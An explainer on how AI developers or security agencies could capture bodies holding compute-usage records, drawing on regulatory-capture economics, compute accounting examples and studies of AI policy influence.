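# Capture of compute-record custodians by AI developers or security agencies

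## Compute records, who could hold them, and what capture means

Compute is the processing power that companies use to train and run AI models. Engineers measure it in arithmetic operations or in chip-hours (one chip working for one hour). A compute record shows who used how much compute, when, where and for what type of work. Several proposals for governing AI depend on these records, and therefore on the custodian, the body that stores them and decides who may see them. AI developers, whose activity the records describe, may want the custodian to omit information. Security agencies, meaning intelligence, defence and other national security bodies, may want it to hand over more than its rules allow. Either party has captured the custodian if it gets its way for so long that the custodian's decisions routinely serve it.

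Governments want these records because compute is the part of AI development that outsiders can measure most easily. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, linked in large data centres that few companies own. Without records, regulators mostly depend on what developers report about themselves, and Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, warn that developers have growing incentives to obscure those reports. They argue that records would let officials follow trends in AI development, tie an account to a real company, and reconstruct events after an accident. Governments also want the records for national security. In its rule on remote access to chips, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the US Bureau of Industry and Security reasons that rented computing power can train models for military and intelligence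 work.

### What a compute record contains

Compute providers, the companies that own data centres and rent out or supply their computing power, already collect most of the material for compute records in order to bill customers, detect fraud and keep machines running. Heim and colleagues read providers' privacy policies, interviewed six commercial providers, and sorted the data into layers. The first layer is customer information, such as names, billing addresses, card details, IP addresses and login times. Billing data covers the hardware a customer requested and the hours of use. Providers also measure activity across whole clusters (groups of linked computers that can work on one job), including power draw and network traffic between machines. Some also log how busy each chip and its memory are.

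A customer can fake much of the identity data but would find it very hard, perhaps impossible, to alter billing figures. Someone can disguise a job's power or network pattern, but doing so will probably slow the job down.

From these readings a provider can work out the total compute that a customer used, a step that Heim and colleagues call compute accounting. The simplest version needs only billing data:

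total operations = number of chips × peak operations per second of each chip × seconds of use × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches, and in this version the provider assumes a value for it. A US executive order of 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations for a single training run. Heim and colleagues estimate that a customer would need around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days, at 34% utilisation, to reach that threshold, or about 130 million chip-hours. An estimate based on chip-hours is an upper limit on the size of any one training run, since the customer could have used the same hours to train a dozen smaller models or to answer users' questions.

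The custodian would have to estimate separately whether a job was training at all. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to be recognisable because it would use tens of thousands of chips under a fairly constant load, with regular patterns of communication between them and little internet traffic. Researchers have trained classifiers on such data, and one set reached 95% accuracy at telling AI jobs apart across ten model designs. Heim and colleagues doubt that this would carry over to a working data centre, because the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware. Even a 5% error rate may be too high when an error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Heim and colleagues suggest asking customers to declare what they are doing, checking the declaration against the readings, and investigating where the classifier is unsure. So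 the entry "training run" would be partly the custodian's judgement, often made with the customer's help, and an outside party can influence a judgement far more easily than a meter reading.

A compute record leaves out the customer's code, training data and settings. Providers typically cannot inspect these, by design. According to Lu's *Compute Monitoring* (2025), Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer encryption and "confidential computing", in which the hardware isolates a job so that even the provider cannot read it. Lu argues that customers in the United States can reasonably expect privacy in encrypted content, but that usage figures may get less protection because courts there give people a weaker claim to privacy in information they have handed to a company. However, Heim and colleagues note that some fine-grained readings could expose details of the customer's data.

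The table shows who would want each item. The regulator's uses are based on Heim and colleagues. The benefits to a rival or an intelligence analyst are a straightforward inference from the data.

| Item | To a regulator | To a rival developer | To an intelligence analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity, payment source, IP addresses | Ties a job to a legally responsible company | Reveals who is buying capacity, and from whom | Reveals who pays for an account and where its users log in |
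| Chip type, number and hours | Allows comparison with a reporting threshold | Reveals the size of a competitor's budget | Helps gauge how fast a foreign company is building up |
| Power draw and network traffic | Tests a customer's declaration | Gives clues to how a competitor splits a job across machines | Gives the start and end of a large run, and a site worth watching |
| Chip and memory activity | Sharpens the compute total | Reveals how efficiently a competitor uses its hardware | Gives a rough measure of technical skill |
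| Estimate that a job is training | Picks out developers who owe a report | Gives early warning of a new model | Gives early warning of a new capability |

A developer's rivals would gain most from a compute record before the model is released, while an accident investigator would need it after release, perhaps years later. A custodian that keeps records long enough for investigators to use them therefore spends much of that time holding information that others would pay for.

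Capture matters more when a custodian pools records from several sources. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the main limitation of providers' billing and usage data is that it is incomplete, because each provider sees only its own customers and nobody's billing system covers chips that a developer runs on its own premises. A developer could stay under a threshold at every provider by splitting one training run among several, and only someone who combined the records would notice. Combined records matter to honest developers too. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a developer could combine receipts for all its jobs to prove that it had not trained a model above some threshold. The proof requires every receipt, since a missing one could hide the run that the regulator is looking for.

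### Who could hold the records

Compute providers hold the records today, in scattered form. Heim and colleagues propose making providers official record keepers that would also secure AI systems, verify what customers do and, in some cases, cut off those who break the rules. Providers would often keep detailed records in-house and release them only when the law required it, but would report automatically in cases such as very large training runs. They would then be regulatory intermediaries, third parties that stand between a regulator and those it regulates. Airlines already play this role when they check passengers' identities, and so do banks when they keep records to help stop money laundering.

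The problem is that providers are connected to developers. Microsoft has a partnership with OpenAI, Amazon and Google have ties to Anthropic, and Google and Meta train models in their own data centres. Heim and colleagues would apply the same rules to a company that uses its own chips, even if it calls the use internal, but that company would still keep the record of its own conduct. Chip makers may also come to hold more limited records. Nvidia has a tool for tracking where its chips are, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

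A government agency could also hold the records. It can compel reports and punish false ones, which a private body cannot do without legal authority. But it belongs to the same government as the security agencies, so it would treat a request from them as business between colleagues.

The United States proposed a scheme of this kind in January 2024, which would have divided the records between cloud providers and the Department of Commerce. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule from the department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, was based on two executive orders. Under a 2021 order, American cloud providers would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers. Under Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, they would also have had to report any foreign customer who trained a large AI model that could assist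 malicious cyber activity. The report would have disclosed the existence of the training run and the customer's name, address, means and source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses. The rule would not have covered American developers' runs, but the 2023 order required those developers to report large runs themselves.

Providers would have had to keep identity records for two years after a customer last used or closed an account, a period the department chose so that law enforcement could access the records. Employees and third parties would have had access only on a need-to-know basis. The department added that this limit should not stop providers from sharing security practices and threat information with one another, industry consortia or the US government, as needed and within the law. The exception is reasonable but broad, since a customer's details can start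 to look like threat information once someone suspects the customer. A provider that failed to report a run it knew about, or should have known about, would have been in violation and subject to civil or criminal penalties.

Lu points out that the draft did not require providers to search customers' jobs. She worries that it relied on what a model could be used for. Providers cannot determine that from a count of chip-hours, and the draft did not say how to determine it, so complying might have led them to examine the model's inputs and training data.

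The proposal lost part of its legal basis within a year, when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. The reporting of training runs had rested on that order. A March 2025 copy of AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in an archive of AI laws and policies, still lists the text as proposed and not enacted, and Lu called it a draft rule that autumn. It is unclear whether the department has since formally withdrawn the proposal.

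An independent custodian would collect compute records from all providers, add them up, and release them under published rules, and its board would answer to neither developers nor security agencies. No well-known example exists at the end of 2026, though a small or private arrangement could exist without much publicity. The closest prospect is a standards body that OpenAI said in September 2026 it was working on with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the body's reported name and says it is modeled on FINRA, through which the American securities industry regulates its own brokers. In July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) had described the design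 of a FINRA-style regulator as still open. Setting standards is a different job from keeping compute records, and a body founded by three AI developers would need a lot of work before anyone could call it independent of them. Evidence about how an independent custodian behaves therefore has to come from comparable institutions in other fields.

### What counts as capture

Capture means that a body's decisions shift lastingly from serving its public purpose to serving the interests of an outside party. In a custodian, the two main signs would be suppression and over-disclosure. Suppression means leaving out, altering or failing to report a record that the rules require the custodian to keep or report. Over-disclosure means giving a party more data than the rules allow. Either can also result from a clerical mistake, so a single instance is weak evidence of capture.

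Suppose a developer's chip-hours add up to more than the reporting threshold, but it tells the custodian that it trained several small models, none of which needed a report. If the custodian compares this explanation with the network readings and decides for itself, that is ordinary consultation, and refusing to listen would make its records worse. If an employee drops the entry in return for money, that is corruption, a crime one person can commit once while the rest of the institution stays sound. Capture can happen without a bribe, and perhaps without anyone breaking the law, if over some years the custodian stops checking its largest developers' explanations because they have usually been right, or because checking is slow and leads to quarrels. The staff may sincerely believe they are being practical.

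The same goes for security agencies. A custodian that receives a valid court order for one customer's records and hands over only those records is cooperating lawfully, even if the customer objects. If it sends the whole month's file to save everyone time, it has over-disclosed, and if this becomes routine, it has been captured. American courts apply a related test to private companies. As Lu explains, a company that searches its customers' data mainly to assist the government can become a government agent, and constitutional limits on searches then apply to it. That test concerns a particular search, though, whereas capture is a pattern over time.

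This account of capture assumes that the custodian has a stated purpose to drift away from. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the 2024 proposal as a way to stop foreign hackers from using American cloud services against national security. Passing a suspect's details to a security agency would have served that aim directly, so it would be odd to call it capture. The same transfer from a custodian whose rules mentioned only AI safety would be over-disclosure. The proposal also openly had the Secretary of Commerce consult the Secretary of Defense, the Director of National Intelligence and others before exempting a provider from the identity checks, but it left the decision to the Secretary of Commerce. If a custodian's founding rules are vague about what the records are for, nobody will be able to show that it has been serving someone else.

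Information asymmetry, which means that one party knows much more than another about the matter between them, often comes up in explanations of how capture happens. A developer knows what its training run was for, while the custodian has chip counts and power readings and may have to ask the developer what they mean.

The revolving door is the movement of staff between an oversight body and the organisations with a stake in its decisions. A custodian of compute records would probably recruit engineers from AI developers and analysts from security agencies, and some would expect to go back.

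## Why a custodian gives way to outside parties

An engineer at the custodian who hopes to work for an AI developer has a reason to do that developer favours. Whether the engineer does so depends on what the developer can offer or threaten, and on the likelihood and consequences of getting caught. Economists have modelled choices like this since the 1970s, with railways, airlines and utilities in mind. Their models apply fairly well to a developer that wants a record hidden, but less well to a security agency that wants one handed over.

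### Why a few companies can outweigh the public

Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. He opposed the view that governments regulate to protect the public and sometimes do it badly. He treated regulation as something political parties supply to industries in exchange for votes and resources such as campaign money and jobs for party workers. An industry may want cash subsidies, limits on new competitors, measures against substitute products, or fixed prices.

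Industries tend to win because each company has more at stake than each consumer. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million consumers one dollar and earns ten companies 10 million dollars each. The companies will hire lobbyists, while hardly any consumer will take the time to read about the rule. ProMarket (2021), an economics publication, traces this reasoning to the economist Mancur Olson, who held that a compact group organises more easily than a scattered one.

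Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks took business from railways mainly on short journeys, so he expected railways to fight heavy trucks less in states where the average rail journey was long. Consistent with his prediction, each extra 100 miles of average rail haul went with a limit about 2,900 pounds higher for four-wheeled trucks, after he allowed for road quality and the number of trucks on farms. His second test, on when states began to license occupations such as barbers and dentists, gave weaker evidence. More than half of the estimated effects were statistically insignificant, and he conceded that the results were not robust.

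A custodian of compute records does not run for election, so campaign money would reach it only through politicians. But the stakes are just as uneven. Few companies train leading models, and each would know what a missing record was worth to it. Complete records benefit everyone slightly, and people might notice the benefit only after an accident. Large developers might also favour record-keeping rules that small rivals could not afford to follow, which would be a mild way of keeping competitors out. Security agencies fit this account less well because they have no market to protect. But they are compact and well informed, and few members of the public would know enough to oppose them.

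Stigler thought it pointless to preach to regulators who served the railways. He advised changing their political support and rewarding them on a basis unrelated to what they did for the companies.

### Paying a supervisor to stay quiet

In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, a 1988 working paper published in a journal in 1991, Laffont and Tirole asked what a regulator's private knowledge is worth to the company it watches. Their model has three parties: a firm, an agency that supervises it, and Congress, which sets the terms and pays. The firm's costs are naturally low or high, and only the firm knows which. The agency has the time and expertise to investigate, and with some probability it finds proof. It can then show Congress the proof or pretend it found nothing, but it cannot invent proof.

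If Congress doesn't know a firm's costs, a low-cost firm can claim to be a high-cost one and keep the difference as profit. An honest report from the agency would eliminate that profit, so the firm would spend up to that amount to keep the agency silent. A high-cost firm has no reason to offer the agency anything because it has nothing to hide.

Laffont and Tirole consider outright bribes uncommon. A firm is more likely to hold out the prospect of a job, cultivate friendships, refrain from criticising the agency in public, or help politicians who have influence over it. Such favours usually cost the firm more than they are worth to the official, who might have preferred cash, and the risk of legal trouble adds to the cost. To keep the agency honest, Congress must therefore ensure that:

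extra reward for reporting proof ≥ value of silence to the firm ÷ (1 + λ)

Here λ is the extra amount the firm spends to deliver one dollar's worth of benefit. Suppose silence is worth $12 million to the firm and λ is 0.5. The firm can then deliver benefits worth at most $8 million, so Congress must make an honest report worth at least that much to the agency.

Few public bodies could pay 8 million dollars for one honest report. In the model, Congress can instead reduce what the firm gains from the agency's silence. The low-cost firm profits by accepting a contract meant for high-cost firms, and it profits more when that contract strongly rewards cost-cutting. If Congress weakens those rewards, society loses some savings because high-cost firms put less effort into cutting costs, but the low-cost firm has less profit to protect by corrupting the agency.

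Something similar might work for compute records. If crossing a single reporting threshold triggers expensive duties, a developer can gain a lot by leaving out a modest number of chip-hours. Duties that grew gradually with compute would reduce the gain from any one omission, but they would also create some paperwork for smaller developers who would otherwise have none.

The agency's power to conceal information is useful only to parties who want it concealed. In the model, consumers who want the firm to produce more have no reason to bribe the agency, because Congress orders more output when it knows the truth. Likewise, a developer trying to prove that it stayed under a threshold gains nothing from a corrupt custodian.

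Two differences limit the comparison. The agency in the model holds hard evidence, but a custodian has to judge whether a job was a training run, and it can bias that judgement in a developer's favour without hiding any document. The model also leaves out over-disclosure, since nobody in it wants a copy of the agency's proof for another purpose.

### The custodian as an intermediary

The supervisor in that model is a public agency, but many proposals would leave compute records with cloud companies or an independent body. *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) models such arrangements with a regulator that makes the rules, a target that must follow them, and a regulatory intermediary. The intermediary may monitor the target, supply expertise, help put the rules into practice, or build trust among those involved. With compute records, the regulator would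 probably be a government department, the target an AI developer, and the intermediary the custodian.

Intermediaries have goals of their own. *Enriching the RIT Framework* (2017), a companion article by the same three scholars, links capture to an intermediary's character, goals and origins, and stresses the importance of who selects it. (RIT stands for regulator, intermediary and target.) A compute provider wants to keep its largest customers, whatever its duties as a record keeper. A custodian founded by developers might depend on them for money and technical help, and one founded by a defence ministry might recruit most of its analysts from intelligence work. These custodians could favour an outside party from the start, without any offer or threat.

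Capture can run in several directions among the developer, the custodian and the government department. A developer that wins over the custodian is an example of a target capturing an intermediary. An intermediary could capture a regulator if the department came to rely on figures it could not check, so that the custodian in effect made its decisions. According to *Private regulatory capture via harmonization* (2019), researchers had examined both of these kinds of capture but had paid little attention to regulators that do the capturing themselves.

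Pressure from a security agency most resembles the neglected case, because one part of the government is using the intermediary for its own ends. But a security agency would usually be a fourth party, with its own powers and no responsibility for AI regulation, and the department in charge might not know about its request. According to the 2019 study, regulators can be expected to attempt capture where rules cross borders and regulators compete or conflict. A provider with data centres in several countries could easily end up in that position.

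### Threats as well as rewards

A security agency may have little to offer an official, but it can make the official's life difficult. *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) models an outside group that uses rewards and punishments together. The title, "silver or lead", refers to the choice between a bribe and a bullet that drug cartels gave Colombian judges. The punishment can also be a lawsuit or a smear campaign.

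In the model, the official earns a salary w. The group offers a bribe b for a favour and threatens a punishment p for refusing. Doing the favour costs the official c, which can stand for a bad conscience, the trouble of keeping a secret, or the risk of detection. The official gives way if:

w + b − c ≥ w − p

The salary appears on both sides and cancels out, which leaves b + p ≥ c. A dollar's worth of threat therefore has the same effect as a dollar of bribe. A group that can threaten needs to pay less, so small payments are poor evidence of weak influence. Threats can also require few resources, since the group has to carry them out only against officials who refuse. In June 2002, the Colombian guerrilla group FARC demanded that 463 mayors resign. Two months later, two were dead and 222 had resigned.

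Dal Bó and colleagues also conclude that when influence gets cheaper, groups that could not have afforded the full bribe start to seek favours. They add that threats make public office less attractive, so able people take other jobs. A custodian would need engineers who could earn far more at a developer, and the prospect of lawsuits or hostile press would make it even harder to recruit them.

Lawsuits are probably the most realistic threat from a developer. During Argentina's economic collapse in 2002, banks found it easy to sue the officials who regulated them. The central bank's new president, Mario Blejer, asked for legal immunity, partly because he was struggling to attract good directors, and resigned after Congress refused. Dal Bó and colleagues find that immunity reduces capture where courts are bad at throwing out false accusations, but increases it where courts work well, because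 there it mostly protects corrupt officials. A custodian in a country with good courts might do better to pay its officials' legal bills than to seek immunity for them.

Some evidence suggests that rewards and threats substitute for each other in this way. *Plata y Plomo* compares Italian municipalities just above and just below a cut-off for higher official pay. Higher pay led to more criminal attacks on members of municipal cabinets, and better-paid politicians were more likely to prevent corruption in public contracts. They probably refused more often because they had more to lose, so criminals turned to violence. (Salary makes no difference in the simplest model, but it does if an official who is exposed loses the job.) *Money Talks to Autocrats, Bullets Whistle to Democrats* (How Choon, Marcolongo and Pinotti, 2024) found that attacks on politicians increase before elections in democracies,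 while bribes increase after elections in autocracies. Both studies concern crime and violence, so they apply to lawsuits, careers and security clearances only by analogy, although the official's calculation has the same form.

### When an official gives way

For a custodian, the main cost of doing a favour is usually the risk of exposure. Setting conscience aside for the moment, an official gives way when:

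value of the reward + penalty for refusing > chance of exposure × cost of exposure

Suppose a developer wants an official to leave one of its training runs out of the records, and hints at future jobs worth 5 million dollars. Exposure would cost the official 10 million in lost earnings, fines and reputation. If the chance of exposure is 20%, the expected cost is 2 million and the official gives way. At 60%, the expected cost is 6 million and the official refuses. The developer could still succeed at 60% by also threatening something that would cost the official more than 1 million, such as a years-long lawsuit.

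Suppose that a security agency wants records it has no right to see, and offers nothing in return. Secrecy rules keep the request from customers, journalists and most of the official's colleagues, so the chance of exposure is only 2%. The expected cost of giving way falls to 0.2 million, and the official will give way if the agency threatens a larger loss. Losing a security clearance could easily cost an official more than that if their next job required one. A custodian that watched its staff only for suspicious payments and job offers would miss this case.

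These figures are invented, but they suggest that for requests made in secret, a reviewer who sees every transfer is likely to achieve more than a heavier penalty. If the agency's threat were worth 1 million dollars and the chance of exposure were 2%, the custodian could deter the official only by making exposure cost 50 million, which is more than most people have to lose. Raising the chance of exposure to 10% would have the same effect while leaving the cost at the original 10 million.

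Conscience can affect the official's decision in both cases. An official who would give up 4 million dollars to avoid betraying the job would turn down the developer's 5 million even at a 20% chance of exposure, because the total cost of giving way would be 6 million. But conscience may help the security agency, because an official who believes that the records will protect the country may hand them over gladly, without any threat.

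Capture also involves many decisions, and the risk of exposure can add up across them. If each secret handover had an independent 2% chance of exposure, there would be about a 51% chance that at least one of 35 handovers came to light. An official who considered each request alone might agree to all of them and be more likely than not to get caught. The total risk would be much lower if one secrecy order protected the whole series.

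### Four ways for a custodian to fail

Developers are the obvious suspects for suppression and security agencies for over-disclosure, but each may want either one.

| Outside party | Failure | What it wants | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Suppression | The custodian to omit or shrink the developer's own large training run | A mismatch with the provider's bills or power use |
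| AI developer | Over-disclosure | Rivals' records, for early warning of their models and budgets | Access logs, or a rival that notices a competitor reacting too early |
| Security agency | Suppression | No trace of military or intelligence computing | A gap in the provider's totals, if the people who see it may speak |
| Security agency | Over-disclosure | More customers' data than a legal order covers | Access logs, or an employee who reports the transfer |

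A security agency could have a legitimate reason for wanting military computing left out of the records, because an entry for a classified training run would help a foreign government work out the run's size and timing. Omitting the run is suppression only if the custodian's rules require an entry. In that case, people would use the custodian's totals without knowing they are wrong.

Over-disclosure is generally harder to detect than deletion. Someone may discover a deletion by comparing the custodian's total with a provider's bills, but copying a record leaves the original in place, so a check for completeness does not reveal it. The only trace may be in the access log, which helps only if someone outside the arrangement reads it. Because exposure is less likely, an outside party can get a copy with a weaker reward or threat than it would need to get a deletion. When several outside parties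 apply pressure at once, the custodian also has to consider that one may gain from exposing a favour to another.

### How anyone could prove capture

These models describe how a custodian could give way, but they do not establish how often regulators have done so. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that people assert capture far more often than they prove it. They compare the usual evidence to a quarrel between a father and son a few days before the father is murdered. Police would want to question the son, but no court should convict him because of the quarrel. Similarly, an official who takes a job with a regulated company deserves investigation, but the move alone proves little.

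Richard Olney's 1892 letter to a railway president is weak evidence that the Interstate Commerce Commission was captive, though scholars have quoted it as such ever since. Olney, a railway lawyer, advised against seeking the repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act and predicted that the commission it had created would increasingly take the railways' view as it aged. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter contains only a prediction, from a man with a possible interest in the matter.

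They also object to Stigler inferring a regulation's purpose from who gained by it. Almost any rule makes somebody better off, so a search for winners will nearly always find some. Carpenter (2013), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, adds that a decision may match an industry's wishes because the industry and the public wanted the same thing. This objection applies to the truck study, since states with long rail journeys may have allowed heavier trucks because their farmers and shops needed them, regardless of what the railways wanted.

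For a claim of capture, Carpenter and Moss set three requirements:

- The claimant must say what the public interest is, in terms specific enough that someone could show the claim to be mistaken.
- Policy must have shifted away from that interest and towards the special interest.
- The special interest must have sought the shift, through actions effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

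They doubt that even the strongest American example fully passes. The Civil Aeronautics Board probably comes closest. Stigler noted that it had not allowed a single new trunk airline since it was created in 1938. But they think proof that the airlines deliberately caused this is still elusive.

A custodian's founding rules could meet the first requirement by stating clearly what the records are for. An auditor could look for a shift by measuring the share of developers' explanations that the custodian accepted without checking. If that share rose over several years while spot checks kept finding as many false explanations as before, something would have gone wrong. To show that developers were responsible, the auditor would need evidence from before the change, such as messages, job offers or threats.

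That last step would be especially hard with a security agency, because the secrecy that protects the official also hides the evidence. Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard may miss some real capture, but think exaggerated claims of capture are currently the more common error. They reached that view mainly by studying regulators whose decisions journalists, courts and legislators can examine. For a custodian that works under secrecy orders, missing real capture seems the greater danger.

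A definition of capture that requires intent also excludes a custodian that stops checking developers' explanations out of habit, without any developer's encouragement. This is fair when the aim is to assign blame. But people who rely on the records suffer the same harm whether or not anyone intended the lapse, so an overseer should be ready to correct it before anyone has proved what caused it.

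Carpenter and Moss also distinguish degrees of capture. Capture is weak if the public still gains from the regulation, though less than it should, and strong if the public would be better off scrapping or replacing it. A custodian that hid one developer's training runs would still have useful records on everyone else, which sounds like weak capture. But its records could not prove that a developer stayed under a threshold, because that proof requires complete records.

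## Influence from AI developers through control of information

An AI developer can influence a custodian without offering or threatening anything, because the custodian depends on it for facts. The developer's information advantage is small when a meter takes a reading, but grows as people interpret the reading and decide whether the developer must report to the government.

### From the meter to the report

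| Step | Who supplies the facts | Who can check them |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring chip use | The compute provider, sometimes with the chip maker's tools | An inspector with access to the provider's systems |
| Classifying the job | The provider's software and the developer's declaration | The custodian, from power and network readings but without the code |
| Estimating the compute | The provider for chip-hours, the chip maker for peak speed, and perhaps the developer for utilisation | The custodian, if it receives readings from inside the chips |
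| Comparing the total with a legal threshold | The developer, which knows which jobs belong to one model | A custodian with records from every provider |
| Reporting | The developer or the provider, depending on the rules | A regulator that makes spot checks, or an employee who speaks up |

A provider could alter the billing figures it produces, though its customers hardly could. Heim and colleagues note that no major provider publishes its exact procedures for allocating, measuring and invoicing usage, so an outsider cannot reconstruct how a total was calculated. Performance counters, which count the instructions a chip executes, give more precise figures, but reading them may require a tool from the chip's maker. Power use is only a rough cross-check because it does not rise in proportion to the work done.

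To classify a job, a provider has to distinguish training from early experiments, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data) and answering users' questions. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers collect labelled examples of these jobs on each type of large cluster and use them to set cut-offs or train a classifier. Few companies run frontier training jobs, so the most realistic examples would come from the developers whose later jobs the classifier would judge. Heim and colleagues expect developers to have stronger incentives to disguise their jobs as models become more lucrative, and compare such disguise to "structuring", in which criminals split a large bank transaction into small ones to avoid an automatic report.

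Splitting a training run among providers also makes it harder to tell whether the run exceeds a reporting threshold. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to estimate both the total compute a customer uses and how fast the customer uses it, since the speed would reveal a cluster large enough for a reportable run. The custodian might still have to ask the developer whether jobs at two providers had produced one model.

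Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could protect privacy by reporting only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This would keep most customers' data away from the government, but it would also let the provider decide what counts as suspicious. A regulator that received no reports could not tell whether the provider had found nothing or had not looked.

### How one assumption can decide the result

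Suppose a developer rents 32,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip can perform up to 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so at full speed the chips would perform:

32,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.49 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations

Training runs never reach full speed, because chips have to wait for data and for one another. At 40% utilisation, this run would total about 9.95 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, just under the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold in California's 2025 law on frontier AI models. At 45%, it would total about 1.12 × 10<sup>26</sup> and exceed the threshold. The run would reach the threshold at about 40.2% utilisation, or at 40% if it continued for another ten or eleven hours.

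A custodian that has only billing data must assume a utilisation or ask the developer for it. Engineers measure utilisation in more than one way. Some count only the arithmetic that the model requires, while others also count calculations that the chips repeat to save memory, which gives a higher figure for the same run. A developer that preferred the lower figure might therefore be able to report it without lying.

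The peak speed can also be disputed, because many AI chips run faster when they use less precise numbers, and the developer's code sets the precision.

A custodian could avoid the argument by fixing a default in advance. If it assumed 50% for everyone, this run would count as 1.24 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations unless the developer used chip readings to prove a lower figure. Inefficient developers would have more to prove, which seems tolerable. The custodian could also record a range instead of a single total, so a regulator would see that the run was close to the threshold.

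### When the provider profits from the developer

In an ordinary sale, an invoice is fairly trustworthy because the provider loses money if it counts too few chip-hours and the customer complains if it counts too many. This check weakens when the provider owns part of the customer and disappears when they are the same company, as at Google and Meta.

Microsoft said in October 2025 that it held roughly 27% of OpenAI, and Amazon's announced investment in Anthropic had reached $8 billion by the end of 2024. Google has also invested in Anthropic, though it develops competing models. If a missed report spared OpenAI or Anthropic a delay, that developer's investors would share the benefit.

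Heim and colleagues see unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting when a compute provider and an AI developer are close partners, because both companies gain from rapid progress in AI. They recommend more outside scrutiny and perhaps a whistleblower scheme. In the longer term, they suggest rules to keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers, which a government could enforce through operating licences or access to advanced chips. They would also consider using competition law to limit the closest partnerships. The US Federal Trade Commission began an inquiry into these partnerships in January 2024, but it was concerned with competition, not the accuracy of records.

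A financial stake gives a provider a motive to falsify records, but does not prove that any provider has done so. A large cloud company that falsified records would also risk losing the trust of thousands of other customers. The same stake also tempts a provider to disclose too much. A provider that trains its own models, or part-owns a company that does, may also rent chips to rival developers, and its billing department can see how much computing power those rivals use.

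### Overwhelming the custodian with information

A developer can also gain influence by supplying too much information, all of it accurate. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, describes how this happens when American agencies write rules, especially the Environmental Protection Agency's rules on pollution and toxic substances. The law requires an agency to consider everything it receives but does not require senders to be brief. Companies can send so many letters, technical comments and petitions for reconsideration that public interest groups run out of the money or expertise to read them all, which lets companies wear down their opponents without persuading them. Wagner calls this information capture, meaning control over a decision through excessive information and the expense and effort of processing it.

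Information capture can happen even when officials are determined to resist it or the company does not mean to manipulate anyone. Suppose an analyst at a custodian asks why a developer did not declare two million chip-hours as training. The developer replies with 6,000 pages of job logs, labelled with its internal code names, and a one-page summary. An analyst with 40 other open queries could reasonably accept the summary without reading the logs. After a few years of this, the custodian's record in effect consists of the developer's summaries.

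Wagner blames the lack of filters that would make participants process information before they submit it. A custodian could probably set stricter filters than an American agency can. It could require a standard form, limit the length of explanations, and count unexplained chip-hours as training. Wagner also suggests setting the dominant companies against one another, so that each exposes weaknesses in the others' submissions. This would be awkward for compute records, because a rival could check a developer's explanation only by seeing data that the custodian is supposed to protect.

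### Trusting people who seem like colleagues

The analyst might also accept the summary out of respect for the engineer who wrote it. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, argues that theories of regulation had mostly assumed that officials rationally pursue either their own material interests or their considered view of good policy. He thinks officials are also open to influences that have little to do with argument or reward. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, quote his three channels of influence. Regulators are more likely to adopt the views of people they see as part of their own group, people in their social networks, and people of higher status.

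Kwak's examples come from American banking. In 1992 a Californian, Barbara Smiley, sued Citibank over late fees on her credit card. During the case, the main regulator of national banks, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest. Under federal law, this meant Citibank had to follow only South Dakota's rules, because it had based its card business there. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator, and Citibank won. In 2003 the same office proposed to free national banks from more state laws and received over 2,700 comment letters. Excluding form letters, most opposed the plan, but the office kept its central part.

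Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, does not claim that this proves capture. Freeing banks from 50 different sets of rules might have made credit cheaper, and a reasonable decision can turn out badly. Kwak also concedes that regulatory decisions have many causes and that data on officials' social ties are hard to find. Cultural capture is therefore a plausible account of how regulators came to share the banks' outlook, but little direct measurement supports it.

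Cultural capture seems a realistic danger for a custodian, whose engineers may have studied with the developers' engineers and may admire their work. Adair Turner, who chaired Britain's Financial Services Authority, described regulators who solved problems together with a bank when they should have been enforcing rules. An analyst who spends a week working with a developer to explain a strange power reading could easily fall into the same habit, even without hoping for a job there. Hiring more engineers would help a custodian that has too much to read, but it could make cultural capture worse if they came from the same circle as the developers' engineers.

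### What studies of AI policy have found

Wei and colleagues looked for these kinds of influence in American AI policy. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with experts from government, research and civil society, a few of them based in Europe. They showed the experts a list of ways industry might influence policy and asked which mattered most. The counts below are the number of interviews in which each kind of influence came up as important.

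| Kind of influence | Interviews |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting (steering which problems and solutions officials discuss) | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Information management (withholding or selectively releasing facts) | 9 |
| Status of industry figures | 7 |
| Information overload | 1 |

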